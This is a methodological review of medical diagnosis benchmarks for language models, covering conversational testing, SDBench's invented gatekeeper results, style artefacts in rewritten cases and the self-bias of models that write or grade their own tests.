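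In the conversation, the tested model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It has up to 50 turns to question the patient, order tests or name a diagnosis. The simulator returns only recorded results, and reports a result as unavailable if the real doctors never did the test. In the full-text version, the model gets the whole script and register at once. This allows a paired comparison of the two formats.

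In a further experiment, shown in the last column of the table, the other models made a diagnosis from the questions and results that GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, had collected. All scores count partly correct diagnoses, such as the right type of disease without the exact subtype.

| Model | Full text | Conversation | Loss in points | Using GLM's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
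| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | n/a |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |

All seven models scored at least 24 points lower in conversation than on the full text, and GPT-6 Luna fell from first place to third. Measuring the loss in points understates the weaker models' decline, because they started with lower scores. Gemma lost fewer points than GPT-6 Luna but more than half of its original accuracy, while GPT-6 Luna lost 44%. When only fully correct diagnoses counted, the best conversational score was 36.6% and the worst was 6.2%.

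Ravenda and colleagues attribute most of the loss to poor questioning, because every model did better with GLM's conversations than with its own. The three weakest models recovered 65% to 71% of their loss this way. But GPT-6 Luna, the strongest model on the full text, recovered only 8.9 of the 36.5 points it had lost, so most of its loss remains unexplained. GLM may not have asked for evidence that GPT-6 Luna could have used.

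The gains also overstate the value of good questions, because GLM's conversations included its written descriptions of any X-rays and other images, which helped models that read images poorly.

Another part of the loss may come from hindsight in the full text, which shows which tests the real doctors chose. In conversation, the model has to think of those tests itself. The loss may therefore reflect both worse questions and the absence of clues that no doctor would have at the start of a real visit.

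The 50-turn limit may also matter, since GPT-6 Luna used nearly all its turns in a typical case and might have done better with more. Gemma also came close to the limit but scored about 22 points lower, so more turns don't guarantee better results.

The script and the register are both rewrites of the published report, so comparing them doesn't show whether rewriting the report changed its difficulty.

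### Why SDBench's gatekeeper invents findings

SDBench is a Microsoft benchmark that also turns NEJM cases into step-by-step encounters, but it handles missing results differently. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built it from 304 difficult hospital cases that the journal published between 2017 and 2025. An encounter works like this:

1. The person or model being tested reads a summary of two or three sentences that doesn't reveal the diagnosis.
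2. They ask questions or order tests, as many as they like.
3. A simulator called the gatekeeper looks up each request in the full case file and replies. It refuses vague requests, and it reveals a finding that would settle the diagnosis only in response to an order for the exact test.
4. They commit to one diagnosis, and a judge model compares it with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.
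5. A separate program estimates what the tests would have cost.

In early trials, doctors and models often asked for information that wasn't in the published case. The gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which hinted that the real doctors hadn't needed it and that the request probably wouldn't help with the diagnosis. This also discouraged reasonable lines of enquiry that the original doctors hadn't followed. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent results that fit the rest of the case, without marking them as invented.

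For example, a model diagnosing the man with the painful toe might order a blood test for uric acid, which is usually high in gout. His source case doesn't include this test, so nobody knows what it would have shown, and any reply could bias the diagnosis. "Not available" would suggest that his doctors got their answer some other way. An invented high value would support gout. An invented normal value would also be realistic, since real patients sometimes have one during an attack, but it could lead the model away from the right answer.

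A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some taken from the case files and some invented. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations added to plain results, and decisive findings given too early. They flagged eight (1.6%) and, after discussing them as a group, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

Even if the physicians would have noticed every leak, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% per reply. The physicians who later attempted the cases made about 14 requests per encounter, so at that rate about 8% of encounters would contain a leak. This is an upper limit, and the earlier finding that laboratory simulators leaked little suggests the real figure is lower.

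The review was not designed to measure difficulty. A reply can pass all four checks and still make a case easier because it is a little too typical of the disease. Measuring that effect would require real results for the same tests, which don't exist when the results are invented.

### How the choice of simulator affects scores

Scores in conversation depend partly on the design of the simulated patient. Ravenda and colleagues instructed theirs to answer briefly, in everyday language, and to reveal only what the model had asked about. They note that a patient who answered an open question with half the script would make the conversation equivalent to the full-text version. The losses of 25 to 37 points therefore apply to a patient who volunteers nothing. Many real patients mention things unprompted, and a more talkative simulator would probably have produced smaller losses.

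In HINDAUDIT, an agent gained 8 points from textbook-like laboratory results, which is more than the gap between the two best models in Hx2Dx. Two benchmarks built on the same cases with different simulators could therefore plausibly rank models differently.

*MTDiag* restricts the simulator more tightly. A model trained on real users' chatbot messages writes the patient's possible replies in advance, and people can review them. During the conversation, another model only chooses among these replies, so the simulated patient can't invent a new symptom halfway through. Every tested model receives replies from the same set. However, an unexpected question may have no suitable reply, and the current release has only a basic set for each symptom. The simulator can also pick the wrong reply, so a case's difficulty can still vary even though the wording of the replies is fixed.

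Hx2Dx used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to play the patient, look up the results and grade the answers, and also tested it as one of the seven models. This doesn't seem to have helped the model much in conversation, where its score had the second-largest drop from full text. But it also graded the full-text answers, so any bias towards its own answers could have raised both scores without changing the drop.

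A builder can measure the simulator's influence by running at least three models on a sample of cases with two simulators from different companies, and then with a brief and a talkative version of one of them. If one model leads another by 4 points with the first simulator but trails it by 2 with the second, the benchmark can't rank those two models. Repeating one setup unchanged shows how much scores vary by chance.

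### MAI-DxO and physicians on the same cases

SDBench is best known for comparing MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, with doctors. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests, and the rest challenge the leading diagnosis, watch the costs and check for mistakes.

In the 2025 version of the study, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 general physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians attempted the 56 newest cases without search engines or other help, and were right 19.9% of the time. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, scored 81.9% on all 304 cases in its standard setting. Nori and colleagues banned searching to keep the physicians from finding the published cases online, but the ban also took away tools they would use at work.

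*Science* published the newer results in October 2026. The physicians could now use reference materials, and the study added a set of more typical emergency cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult NEJM cases | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases and 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases. The physicians' score on the NEJM cases was 16 points higher than in 2025. Reference materials are an obvious explanation, but a different group of physicians could also explain some of the increase.

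The physicians and MAI-DxO started with the same summaries of the rewritten cases, questioned the same gatekeeper and had their answers marked by the same rules, so the physicians didn't score lower because they got a harder set of patients. A few badly written cases are also unlikely to explain differences of 33 and 47 points. The comparison is good evidence that MAI-DxO solves this kind of simulated case much more often than a general physician working alone.

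Testing a system and physicians on the same rewritten cases can't show that rewriting affected both equally. Suppose the system would beat physicians by 30 points on the original encounters, and rewriting raises its score by 12 points and theirs by 2. The benchmark would show a 40-point lead, with 10 points due to rewriting, because using the same cases cancels out only the 2 points that both gained. A language model may have less trouble than a doctor with another model's replies, and most doctors don't examine patients by typing questions into a chat window. The model, unlike the physicians, could also have seen some of the published cases in training, although its score in 2025 was about as high on the newest cases, most of which appeared after its training data ended.

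MAI-DxO and the physicians also chose their own tests, so they received different mixes of real and invented results. If MAI-DxO ordered more tests that the original report didn't cover than the physicians did, its score depended more on the gatekeeper's invented results. Counting the invented results in each encounter would help show whether the difference between the system and the physicians persists in encounters with few or none.

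The scores also don't predict how often MAI-DxO would be right in a clinic. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the NEJM patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so those cases can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. General physicians would refer many such patients to a specialist, and the study didn't test specialists or teams.

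The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they may be affected by hindsight. The *SDBench* project page (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) lists a second set of cases from MIMIC hospital records and describes them as closer in form to discharge summaries. These are probably the emergency cases in the *Science* study. If so, doctors who already knew the diagnosis wrote much of the text that the gatekeeper draws on.

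EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. To test whether SDBench's scores hold for real patients, that study would need to record MAI-DxO's diagnosis before the doctors reach theirs and include patients who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong.

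## Testing whether models answer from the style of the text

A rewriter may use the same phrases in every case, list the findings in the same order, or give more detail in correct answers than in wrong ones. A benchmark builder who wants to know whether these patterns distort scores has to separate three claims, each of which needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | Threat to the score |
|---|---|---|
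| Generated cases look different from human-written ones | Readers or a classifier guess who wrote each case | None by itself |
| The style is correlated with the right answer | A model answers from only part of each item | Yes, if tested models use the correlation |
| A model trained on such text has learned to use that correlation | Researchers train on source or rewritten cases and test on both | Yes |

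Suppose a rewriter starts every case with "A 52-year-old man presents with". The phrase may show that a model wrote the text, but it doesn't help distinguish gout from an infected joint. If the rewriter also words the correct option as "acute gouty arthritis of the right big toe" and the others as "septic arthritis", "pseudogout" and "cellulitis", a model could score well by picking the longest option. A model trained on thousands of such items might learn to do so.

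### Can readers tell which cases a model wrote?

To test whether rewritten cases can be told apart from source cases, a builder can mix the two and have readers label each case as source or rewritten. Each reader should see only one version of any patient's case. A classifier can replace the readers if the builder trains it on some patients and tests it on others. The results should show accuracy on source and rewritten cases separately, because a reader who labels every case as source will be right about all the source cases.

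The largest recent test with medical readers comes from a trial of teaching materials. Zuo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, randomly assigned Chinese medical students and residents to study either five surgical cases that clinicians had prepared from real patients or versions that Gemini 3.0 Pro had generated from the same patients. Three senior surgeons had approved every pair. The analysis covered 386 learners, who judged the source of each case they read.

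| Judgement | Real cases | Generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 80.6% | 51.3% |
| AI-generated | 10.3% | 23.4% |
| Uncertain | 9.1% | 25.3% |

Excluding uncertain answers, the learners correctly identified 89% of the real cases and 31% of the generated ones. The average is 60%, compared with 50% from guessing, so they noticed only a small difference. Each group saw only one kind of case, which probably made the task harder. The clinicians had also turned the real records into structured teaching cases, so both groups read fairly tidy text.

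The learners rated the generated versions of the two most severe cases 0.54 points less realistic on a five-point scale. They also read the generated cases faster. Zuo and colleagues didn't compare the length or structure of the texts, so it's unclear which features made the generated ones seem less realistic.

Whatever the learners noticed doesn't seem to have helped them answer. They scored 6.88 out of 15 on questions about the generated cases and 7.27 on questions about the real ones, a difference that chance could explain. In a separate ten-question test afterwards, the group that had studied generated cases averaged 4.61 and the other group 4.95, a difference of −0.34 points (95% interval −1.01 to 0.34). The interval extends past the half-point loss the team had decided in advance to accept, but it also includes zero, so the trial didn't show that generated cases teach as well as real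 ones, or that they teach worse.

Software can also miss rewritten text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite 500 MedQA questions in four styles, each with a correct and a wrong answer. It then measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the next word. The original questions averaged 8.7, the textbook-style rewrites 8.6, the chatty ones 51.6 and the clinical shorthand 62.0. A detector based on perplexity would catch most of the shorthand but almost none of the textbook rewrites. The next test shows that the rewrites nevertheless contained a useful clue to the right answer.

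### Answering with the findings removed

In a partial-input test, the benchmark's builder removes the information a model should need to answer the question. One version shows only the answer options. Another keeps the patient's age and sex, the setting and the question, but removes the symptoms, examination and test results. If the model still does well, it is getting the answer from something else.

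The baseline for a model's score on rewritten items should be its score on the source items under the same conditions, because human question writers also leave cues to the right answer. Suppose a model that sees only the four answer options picks the right one in 33% of source items and 45% of rewritten ones. The cues added by rewriting then raised the score by 12 points. Comparing 45% with the 25% expected from guessing would attribute 20 points to rewriting, although 8 of them come from cues already in the source items.

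MedNLI, a dataset from 2018, shows how strong the cues in human-written text can be. Physicians read a sentence from a patient's medical history and wrote three statements about the patient, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A model has to sort the statements into these three classes. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained a simple classifier that never saw the patient's history. It sorted 62.6% of the statements correctly, compared with 33.3% from guessing. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the dataset, had already reported a similar score of 61.9 but hadn't identified the cues.

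Herlihy and Rudinger found them by looking for words that were unusually common in one class:

- False statements often described good health, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" and "no history of cancer".
- Possibly true statements named common conditions and habits, such as obesity and smoking.
- True statements used general or cautious words, such as "possible" and "high risk".

The physicians had apparently found quick ways to write each kind of statement. They contradicted notes about very ill patients by writing that something was normal, and 83.8% of the pairs that fit this pattern were in the false class. Length did not help identify the class, since all three kinds averaged between five and six words.

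In the rewritten MedQA items, Sonnet tended to write correct answers somewhat longer than wrong ones. A classifier that used only word count separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on these items, depending on the style, compared with 0.52 on the original MedQA options (0.5 is chance). This is clear evidence that a rewriter can add a style artefact to medical questions. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because most benchmarks keep the original options or have a model write short ones.

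This cue is easy to prevent. For a smaller set of questions from an internet forum, the same team had Sonnet write each wrong answer by changing the correct one as little as possible, and rejected any pair whose lengths differed by more than two words. Word count then scored 0.51. Benchmark builders can also avoid the problem by keeping an exam's original options word for word.

Filtering out items that models can answer from the wording alone is less reliable. Herlihy and Rudinger used an automatic filter to split MedNLI into easy and difficult items, and their classifier's accuracy without the patient's history fell to 40% on the difficult ones. The filter itself caused part of that drop, because it had moved items that similar classifiers could solve into the easy set. A stronger model might still find cues that these simple classifiers missed.

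Partial-input tests can mislead in other ways:

- A good score can reflect medical knowledge. Age and sex alone make some diseases likelier than others. Comparing the source and rewritten versions of the same patients removes most of this effect.
- A poor score can miss cues in the part that the builder removed. If the rewriter always puts the decisive finding last, removing the findings also removes that pattern.
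- A cue may have little effect on the full test. A model that recognises gout from the crystals gains nothing from a longer correct option, so the 12 points in the example are not 12 points of inflation.

The builder can check whether a cue matters on the full test by removing it and rerunning the models on the complete items. If matching the lengths of the options lowers accuracy from 79% to 75%, the models probably used length to choose some of their answers.

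### A crossed training experiment

Removing one cue at a time works only for cues that someone has noticed. A crossed training experiment can detect the effect of a style without anyone knowing which features are responsible. It has three steps:

1. Put some patients in a training group and the rest in a test group, and have the rewriter produce a second version of every case.
2. Train one copy of a model on the source versions of the training cases and another copy on the rewritten versions, with the same answers and settings.
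3. Test both copies on both versions of the test cases.

Here is an invented result:

| Training cases | Accuracy on source cases | Accuracy on rewritten cases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| Rewritten | 61% | 71% | 10 points |

The model trained on source cases scores 4 points higher on the rewritten test than on the source test, although its medical training included no rewritten text. These 4 points are the change in difficulty that a paired comparison measures. The model trained on rewritten cases gains 10 points, and the extra 6 come from the match between its training text and the test text.

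The model trained on rewritten cases leads by only 1 point on source cases, so the 71% in the table, taken alone, would exaggerate how much training improved it. Crediting training with the full 10-point gain would also overstate its effect, because 4 of those points appear without it.

An extra gain is harder to measure than a change in accuracy because it's a difference between two differences. If a fifth of each model's answers change between versions, and the changes in one model are unrelated to those in the other, the margin of error is about 6 points with 400 test cases and 4 points with 1,000. The invented 6-point effect would be borderline with 400 cases. Training results also vary by chance, so the researchers should train each copy several times with different random seeds.

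Both copies need to learn the same answer format, because better formatting can be mistaken for medical skill. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, trained several open models on medical text, much of it generated. One of them, OLMo-2-32B, gained 4.9 points on four medical question sets under a strict rule for extracting its answers, but only 1.7 under a more lenient rule. The original model had often answered in a form that the strict rule couldn't parse, and training corrected that. In the crossed experiment, if both copies have learned the format equally well, it should affect both versions of the test about equally, so most of its effect cancels out of the extra gain.

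### Why the experiment needs a second rewriter

The 6-point gain could still have two explanations. The model may have learned the rewriter's style, such as putting the decisive finding last, or it may have learned to work with the content that rewriting keeps. If every rewritten case omits old injuries and relatives' illnesses, the model gets more practice at short cases with few distractions and less at ignoring irrelevant details.

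A second rewriter, from a different company, can help separate these explanations. It rewrites the same test cases with the same instructions, and the builder checks that both rewritten versions contain the same facts. Suppose the model trained on source cases also scores 64% on the second rewriter's versions. The score of the model trained on the first rewriter's cases then points to one explanation or the other:

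| Its score on the second rewriter's cases | Extra gain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | (65 − 61) − (64 − 60) = 0 points | It learned habits specific to the first rewriter |
| 71% | (71 − 61) − (64 − 60) = 6 points | It learned something both rewriters share, such as the shorter content |

Neither result is conclusive. Language models write alike in many ways, so a gain that carries over could still come from a shared style. A third version written by a physician with exactly the same facts would be a better control, but an expensive one. If the first rewriter invents details that the second doesn't, the gain may disappear because those details are missing.

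This experiment also differs from a test for self-bias, because the tested model may be connected to the rewriter only through its training data.

### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have trained a medical model on source and rewritten cases and tested it on both. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* has the closest results. It ran a crossed experiment, but trained linear probes rather than the language model itself. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, here to predict whether a proposed answer is correct.

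The researchers trained each probe on MedQA items rewritten in one style and tested it on other questions in all four styles. The table shows the mean AUROC across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training style | Textbook | Patient | Clinical shorthand | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 |
| Patient | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| Clinical shorthand | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
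| Chatty | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.730 |

In every column, the best probe is the one trained on that style. We can calculate the extra gain for a pair of styles as in the invented example. The textbook probe scores 0.052 lower on patient text than on textbook text, while the patient probe scores 0.012 higher, so the extra gain is 0.064. Across all six pairs, it ranges from 0.057 to 0.137. The probes learned something about correctness that works in every style, plus something that works best in the style they were trained on.

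These figures are rough because there were only 100 test questions and the researchers chose the best layer of the model for each score using the test items themselves. Sonnet wrote all four styles, so the table compares rewritten texts with one another, not with their source.

The team repeated the main experiment on 100 questions rewritten by a second model, Gemini 3 Flash. The average drop from textbook text to the other styles was 0.079, compared with 0.095 for Sonnet, so the pattern isn't unique to Sonnet. But this repeat trained and tested the probes on Gemini's text, whereas the control described above would train them on one rewriter's text and test them on the other's.

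In another comparison, more worrying for benchmarks, the researchers took probes trained on the textbook-style MedQA rewrites and tested them on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Version of the MedMCQA items | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original questions and answers | 0.561 |
| Questions rewritten as vignettes, original answers | 0.559 |
| Questions and answers both rewritten by Sonnet | 0.727 |

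Rewriting the questions alone didn't change the probes' score, but rewriting the answers as well brought it almost back to the 0.775 they reached on MedQA rewrites. The probes had probably learned, in part, what Sonnet's correct answers look like, including their length. Sonnet's fuller answers may also have stated the medical claims more clearly. Training another set of probes on original items and testing them on both versions would help show how much each explanation matters, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

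Probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answer options, where word count has almost no predictive value, still reached an AUROC of 0.653. The researchers conclude that the probes' signal isn't a length artefact, which seems right for the signal as a whole. But 0.653 is well below 0.775, so cues from the rewriting may account for part of the higher figure. A probe may also use a cue that the language model doesn't use when it answers a question, so these results don't show that the models' own benchmark scores are too high.

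### Medical models trained on generated cases

Developers have trained full medical models on rewritten cases, but without the tests needed to detect whether the models learned to answer from the style of the text. The most relevant example is KMed-31B, which the Korean company NAVER described in November 2026. Its developers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite the presentations of all 13,092 cases in MedCaseReasoning's training set, mainly to remove leaked answers. They trained a specialist model to diagnose the rewritten cases, then combined its skills with those of other specialist models in the final model.

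The developers tested the final model on four multiple-choice tests and two sets of health conversations graded against physicians' criteria, but not on either version of MedCaseReasoning. JAMA Clinical Challenge, which asks for the diagnosis or next step in published cases, is the test closest to the training cases. The model scored 76.1% on it, compared with 75.9% for the general model it was built from. For a separately trained version that reasons at length before answering, the score went from 78.0% to 77.9%. When the developers applied the same method to a different starting model, accuracy rose by about 3 points.

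These results show no large harm to performance on published cases. They can't show whether the model learned Gemini's style, because testing that would also require rewritten test cases. The developers don't report the effect of the rewritten cases separately from that of the other training data.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of generated cases. Their training data included 24,000 synthetic vignettes, about 4% of the total, which an open OpenAI model wrote after seeing examples by clinicians. They retrained two models without these vignettes. A judge model compared answers to 516 other vignettes, all written by clinicians. Leaving out the synthetic vignettes lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's preference score by 7.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 11.3), but no such drop appeared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

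Training on synthetic vignettes helped the smaller model on cases written by people. That is reassuring, because a model that had learned only the generator's habits would have gained little there. But the ablation removed the vignettes together with their generated answers, so the benefit may have come from the answers. The team also had a different model write the answers, but kept the cases the same. Nobody tested the models on new synthetic vignettes, where a learned style would have given them an extra advantage.

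Training on generated text can change a model's scores by changing the style of its answers. The 70-billion-parameter version of the same models gained 10.0 points after training on HealthBench, a set of health conversations also used for KMed-31B. Its answers also became over 50% longer, and longer answers tend to meet more of the grading criteria. Adjusted for length, the gain was 4.6 points. A crossed experiment should therefore score diagnoses against a fixed reference answer, so that longer explanations can't raise the score.

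MedCaseReasoning would be a good dataset for testing whether models answer from style. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote its original case presentations and Gemini wrote the ones for KMed-31B, so thousands of case reports already exist in two versions, one from each model. The experiment would still need a Gemini version of the test cases, a human-written version of each case that stops before the diagnosis, and a check that all three versions contain the same facts, since Gemini's versions omit some results by design.

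## Testing whether the rewriter scores better on its own cases

A model being compared may be familiar with the rewriter's text because it was trained on such text or because it is the rewriter. Self-bias, the extra score a model gets on items it generated, can distort a ranking even when the average difficulty is right. Suppose rewriting leaves the mean accuracy of ten models unchanged, but the rewriter gains 5 points and the other nine lose about half a point each. A rewriter that was 3 points behind the leader would now be more than 2 points ahead. Related models, such as others from the same company, may share part of the advantage.

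But a model may also score high on its own cases because it is the best model, or because its cases are easy for all models.

### A crossed table of rewriters and models

To separate these explanations, a builder can have several models rewrite the same source cases and then test every model on every set. Here is an invented result for three models:

| Tested model | A's cases | B's cases | C's cases |
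|---|---|---|---|
| A | **79%** | 70% | 80% |
| B | 72% | **72%** | 76% |
| C | 66% | 60% | **73%** |

The diagonal, in bold, shows how each model scored on its own cases. B's cases were the hardest, since A and C both got their lowest scores on them. B scored no higher on its own cases than on A's, and lower than on C's, but because its own cases were harder, these scores don't rule out self-bias.

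The other cells show what B would have scored without self-bias:

- On A's cases, B beat C by 6 points. C got 60% on B's cases, so B should have got 66%.
- On C's cases, B trailed A by 4 points. A got 70% on B's cases, so B should again have got 66%.

B actually got 72%, so its self-bias is 6 points. The same calculation gives 3 points for A and 3 for C. C scored 10 points higher on its own cases than its average on the others' cases, but 7 of those points arose because its cases were easier.

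Without self-bias, A would lead B by 4 points on every set. On B's cases, B leads by 2, so a benchmark made only of B's cases would rank the weaker model first.

In real data the two estimates of the expected score will differ, and the builder can average them. If a fifth of each model's answers change from one rewriter's version to another's, independently of the other models' changes, the margin of error for one model's self-bias is about 5 points with 400 source cases and 3 points with 1,000. With 400 cases, B's self-bias of 6 points would barely exceed the margin of error.

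The baseline should exclude models related to the rewriter. If C came from the same company as B and shared its advantage, C's 60% score on B's cases would be too high, and B's self-bias would look too small.

### Silencer's measurements on generated questions

The most detailed study of self-bias in generated benchmarks is by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*. Seven models, all now old, generated questions and answers in maths and language understanding, and each model took all the tests. The team used a human-written benchmark as the baseline:

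- Relative score = the model's accuracy ÷ the mean accuracy of a group of reference models
- Self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on the human-written one

Average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70% on both benchmarks, these figures correspond to about 7 and 4 percentage points.

Dividing by the reference models' accuracy corrects for differences in difficulty, but the result still depends on the human-written benchmark. Yuan and colleagues found signs that some models had seen its questions in training, which would raise those models' baselines and make their self-bias look smaller. The crossed table avoids this problem because it doesn't need a human-written benchmark.

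The team also estimated three causes of self-bias separately:

| Cause | How the team isolated it | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | The model supplies the answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model writes the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini rewords and answers them in place of human annotators | 0.025 | 0.008 |
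| Style | The model paraphrases human-written questions, which keep their human answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers in the answer key have the largest effect because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. If it gives the same wrong answer when writing the key and when taking the test, the mistake counts as correct. The three estimates add up to more than the total, so the causes must overlap.

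The questions came from BenchMaker, a method that *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced. One model writes each question and answer, checks its own work, and rates the difficulty by answering the question several times. The scores of 12 models on BenchMaker's questions correlated at 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, the human-written test that *SILENCER* also used for language understanding. This agreement doesn't rule out self-bias, because one inflated score among twelve barely changes a correlation.

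### How much of this applies to medical cases

A medical rewriter usually starts from a source case with a known diagnosis. If the reference answer comes from the exam or journal article and the rewriter can't change it, the largest cause of self-bias disappears. The style estimate in the table is then the closest match for the bias that remains. At an average accuracy of 70%, it is about 1.4 points in maths and 0.4 in language understanding, which matters only for models that are nearly tied.

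Many medical rewriters do more than paraphrase, though. In LiveClin, for example, o3 wrote and filtered the questions and was then tested on them. A question that passes physicians' review can still favour the model that wrote it. Filtering can also favour the rewriter, because if it discards every case whose diagnosis it can't infer, only cases it can solve remain.

The best medical test of self-bias so far is by Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*. They built records of invented patients from exam questions, and Kimi 2.5 wrote the text. For 100 patients, they had GPT 5.3 write the text again from the same diagnoses, findings and laboratory values, with the same reference answers. Four models then worked from both versions. The table shows how their scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed when GPT 5.3 was the writer:

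| Tested model | Diagnosis | Summary | Finding evidence | Reason for a scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | +0.025 | −0.004 | −0.074 | −0.032 |
| GPT 5.3 | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.144 | −0.012 |
| Opus 4.6 | +0.003 | +0.003 | −0.087 | −0.020 |
| GLM 5 | −0.021 | +0.027 | −0.058 | −0.041 |

If both writers had self-bias, GPT 5.3 should have gained relative to Kimi. GPT's change minus Kimi's equals the sum of their self-biases, which is −0.035, 0.001, −0.070 and 0.020 on the four tasks. The average is slightly negative, so there is no sign that the models score better on their own cases.

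Each score is based on only 48 to 135 items, too few to exclude a self-bias of 1 or 2 points. Park and colleagues' claim that the ranking was essentially unchanged is too strong for the evidence-finding task, where the rank correlation was −0.40, although with four models of similar ability this could easily be chance. Kimi had also helped extract the diagnoses and findings behind the reference answers. Those answers were the same in both versions, so the experiment can't detect any advantage Kimi got from them.

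Other medical checks are less direct. *EpiQAL* (2026) used a Qwen model to generate a benchmark of epidemiology questions. It then used a DeepSeek model to generate new questions from 50 articles for each of the benchmark's three parts. Excluding Qwen and DeepSeek models, the rank correlations between model results on the old and new questions were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00. The remaining models therefore ranked in a fairly similar order on both sets, but this comparison omits the Qwen models, which are the most likely to benefit from Qwen's questions.

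*Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to turn existing cases into new Chinese consultations. The study reports no measurable effect of a model recognising its own text, but it excluded GPT-4.1 from the test as a precaution. Of the three other OpenAI models tested, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 had among the smallest drops from their scores on the original datasets (8.0% and 8.3%), but GPT-4o dropped 10.8%. Qwen3-32B, which is not an OpenAI model, also dropped 8.3%. These figures show no clear advantage for OpenAI's models.

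### Bias from writing the test and bias from grading it

When answers are free text, a model often grades them too, and it may favour its own answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated this bias from the effect of writing the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations.

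Each model ranked itself first on average. To measure bias, Xu and colleagues compared the rank a model got on its own test with its average rank on its two rivals' tests. They then repeated the comparison with models that only wrote or only graded. When the models only wrote, independent translation-scoring software did the grading. When they only graded, the texts came from people. The table shows how many places each model gained:

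| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Graded the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Did both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

All three models showed more bias when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Claude's results fit this best, since Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained more places when they only graded than when they did both, although the human-written texts make that comparison inexact.

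Part of the bias seems to come from repetitive writing. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated the same phrases, and Gemini was better than its rivals at translating its own garbled text. More varied texts usually reduced the bias but rarely removed it. The team compared the 50 texts from each model that were most like its other texts with the 50 that were least like them. When the models only wrote the test, bias fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude. When they also graded, it fell from 0.40 to 0.25 for Gemini and from 0.69 to 0.60 for Claude, but hardly changed for GPT-4.1.

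This problem should be smaller for English medical cases, because models write English well. In a second experiment with chat prompts, Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias in English or Korean, but GPT-4.1 still gained about 0.2 places in both languages.

Fixed answer options remove grading bias because software can mark the answers. A grader that compares a diagnosis with a reference answer can introduce some bias, and one that judges the overall quality of medical advice can introduce much more.

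### Medical graders that favour their own answers

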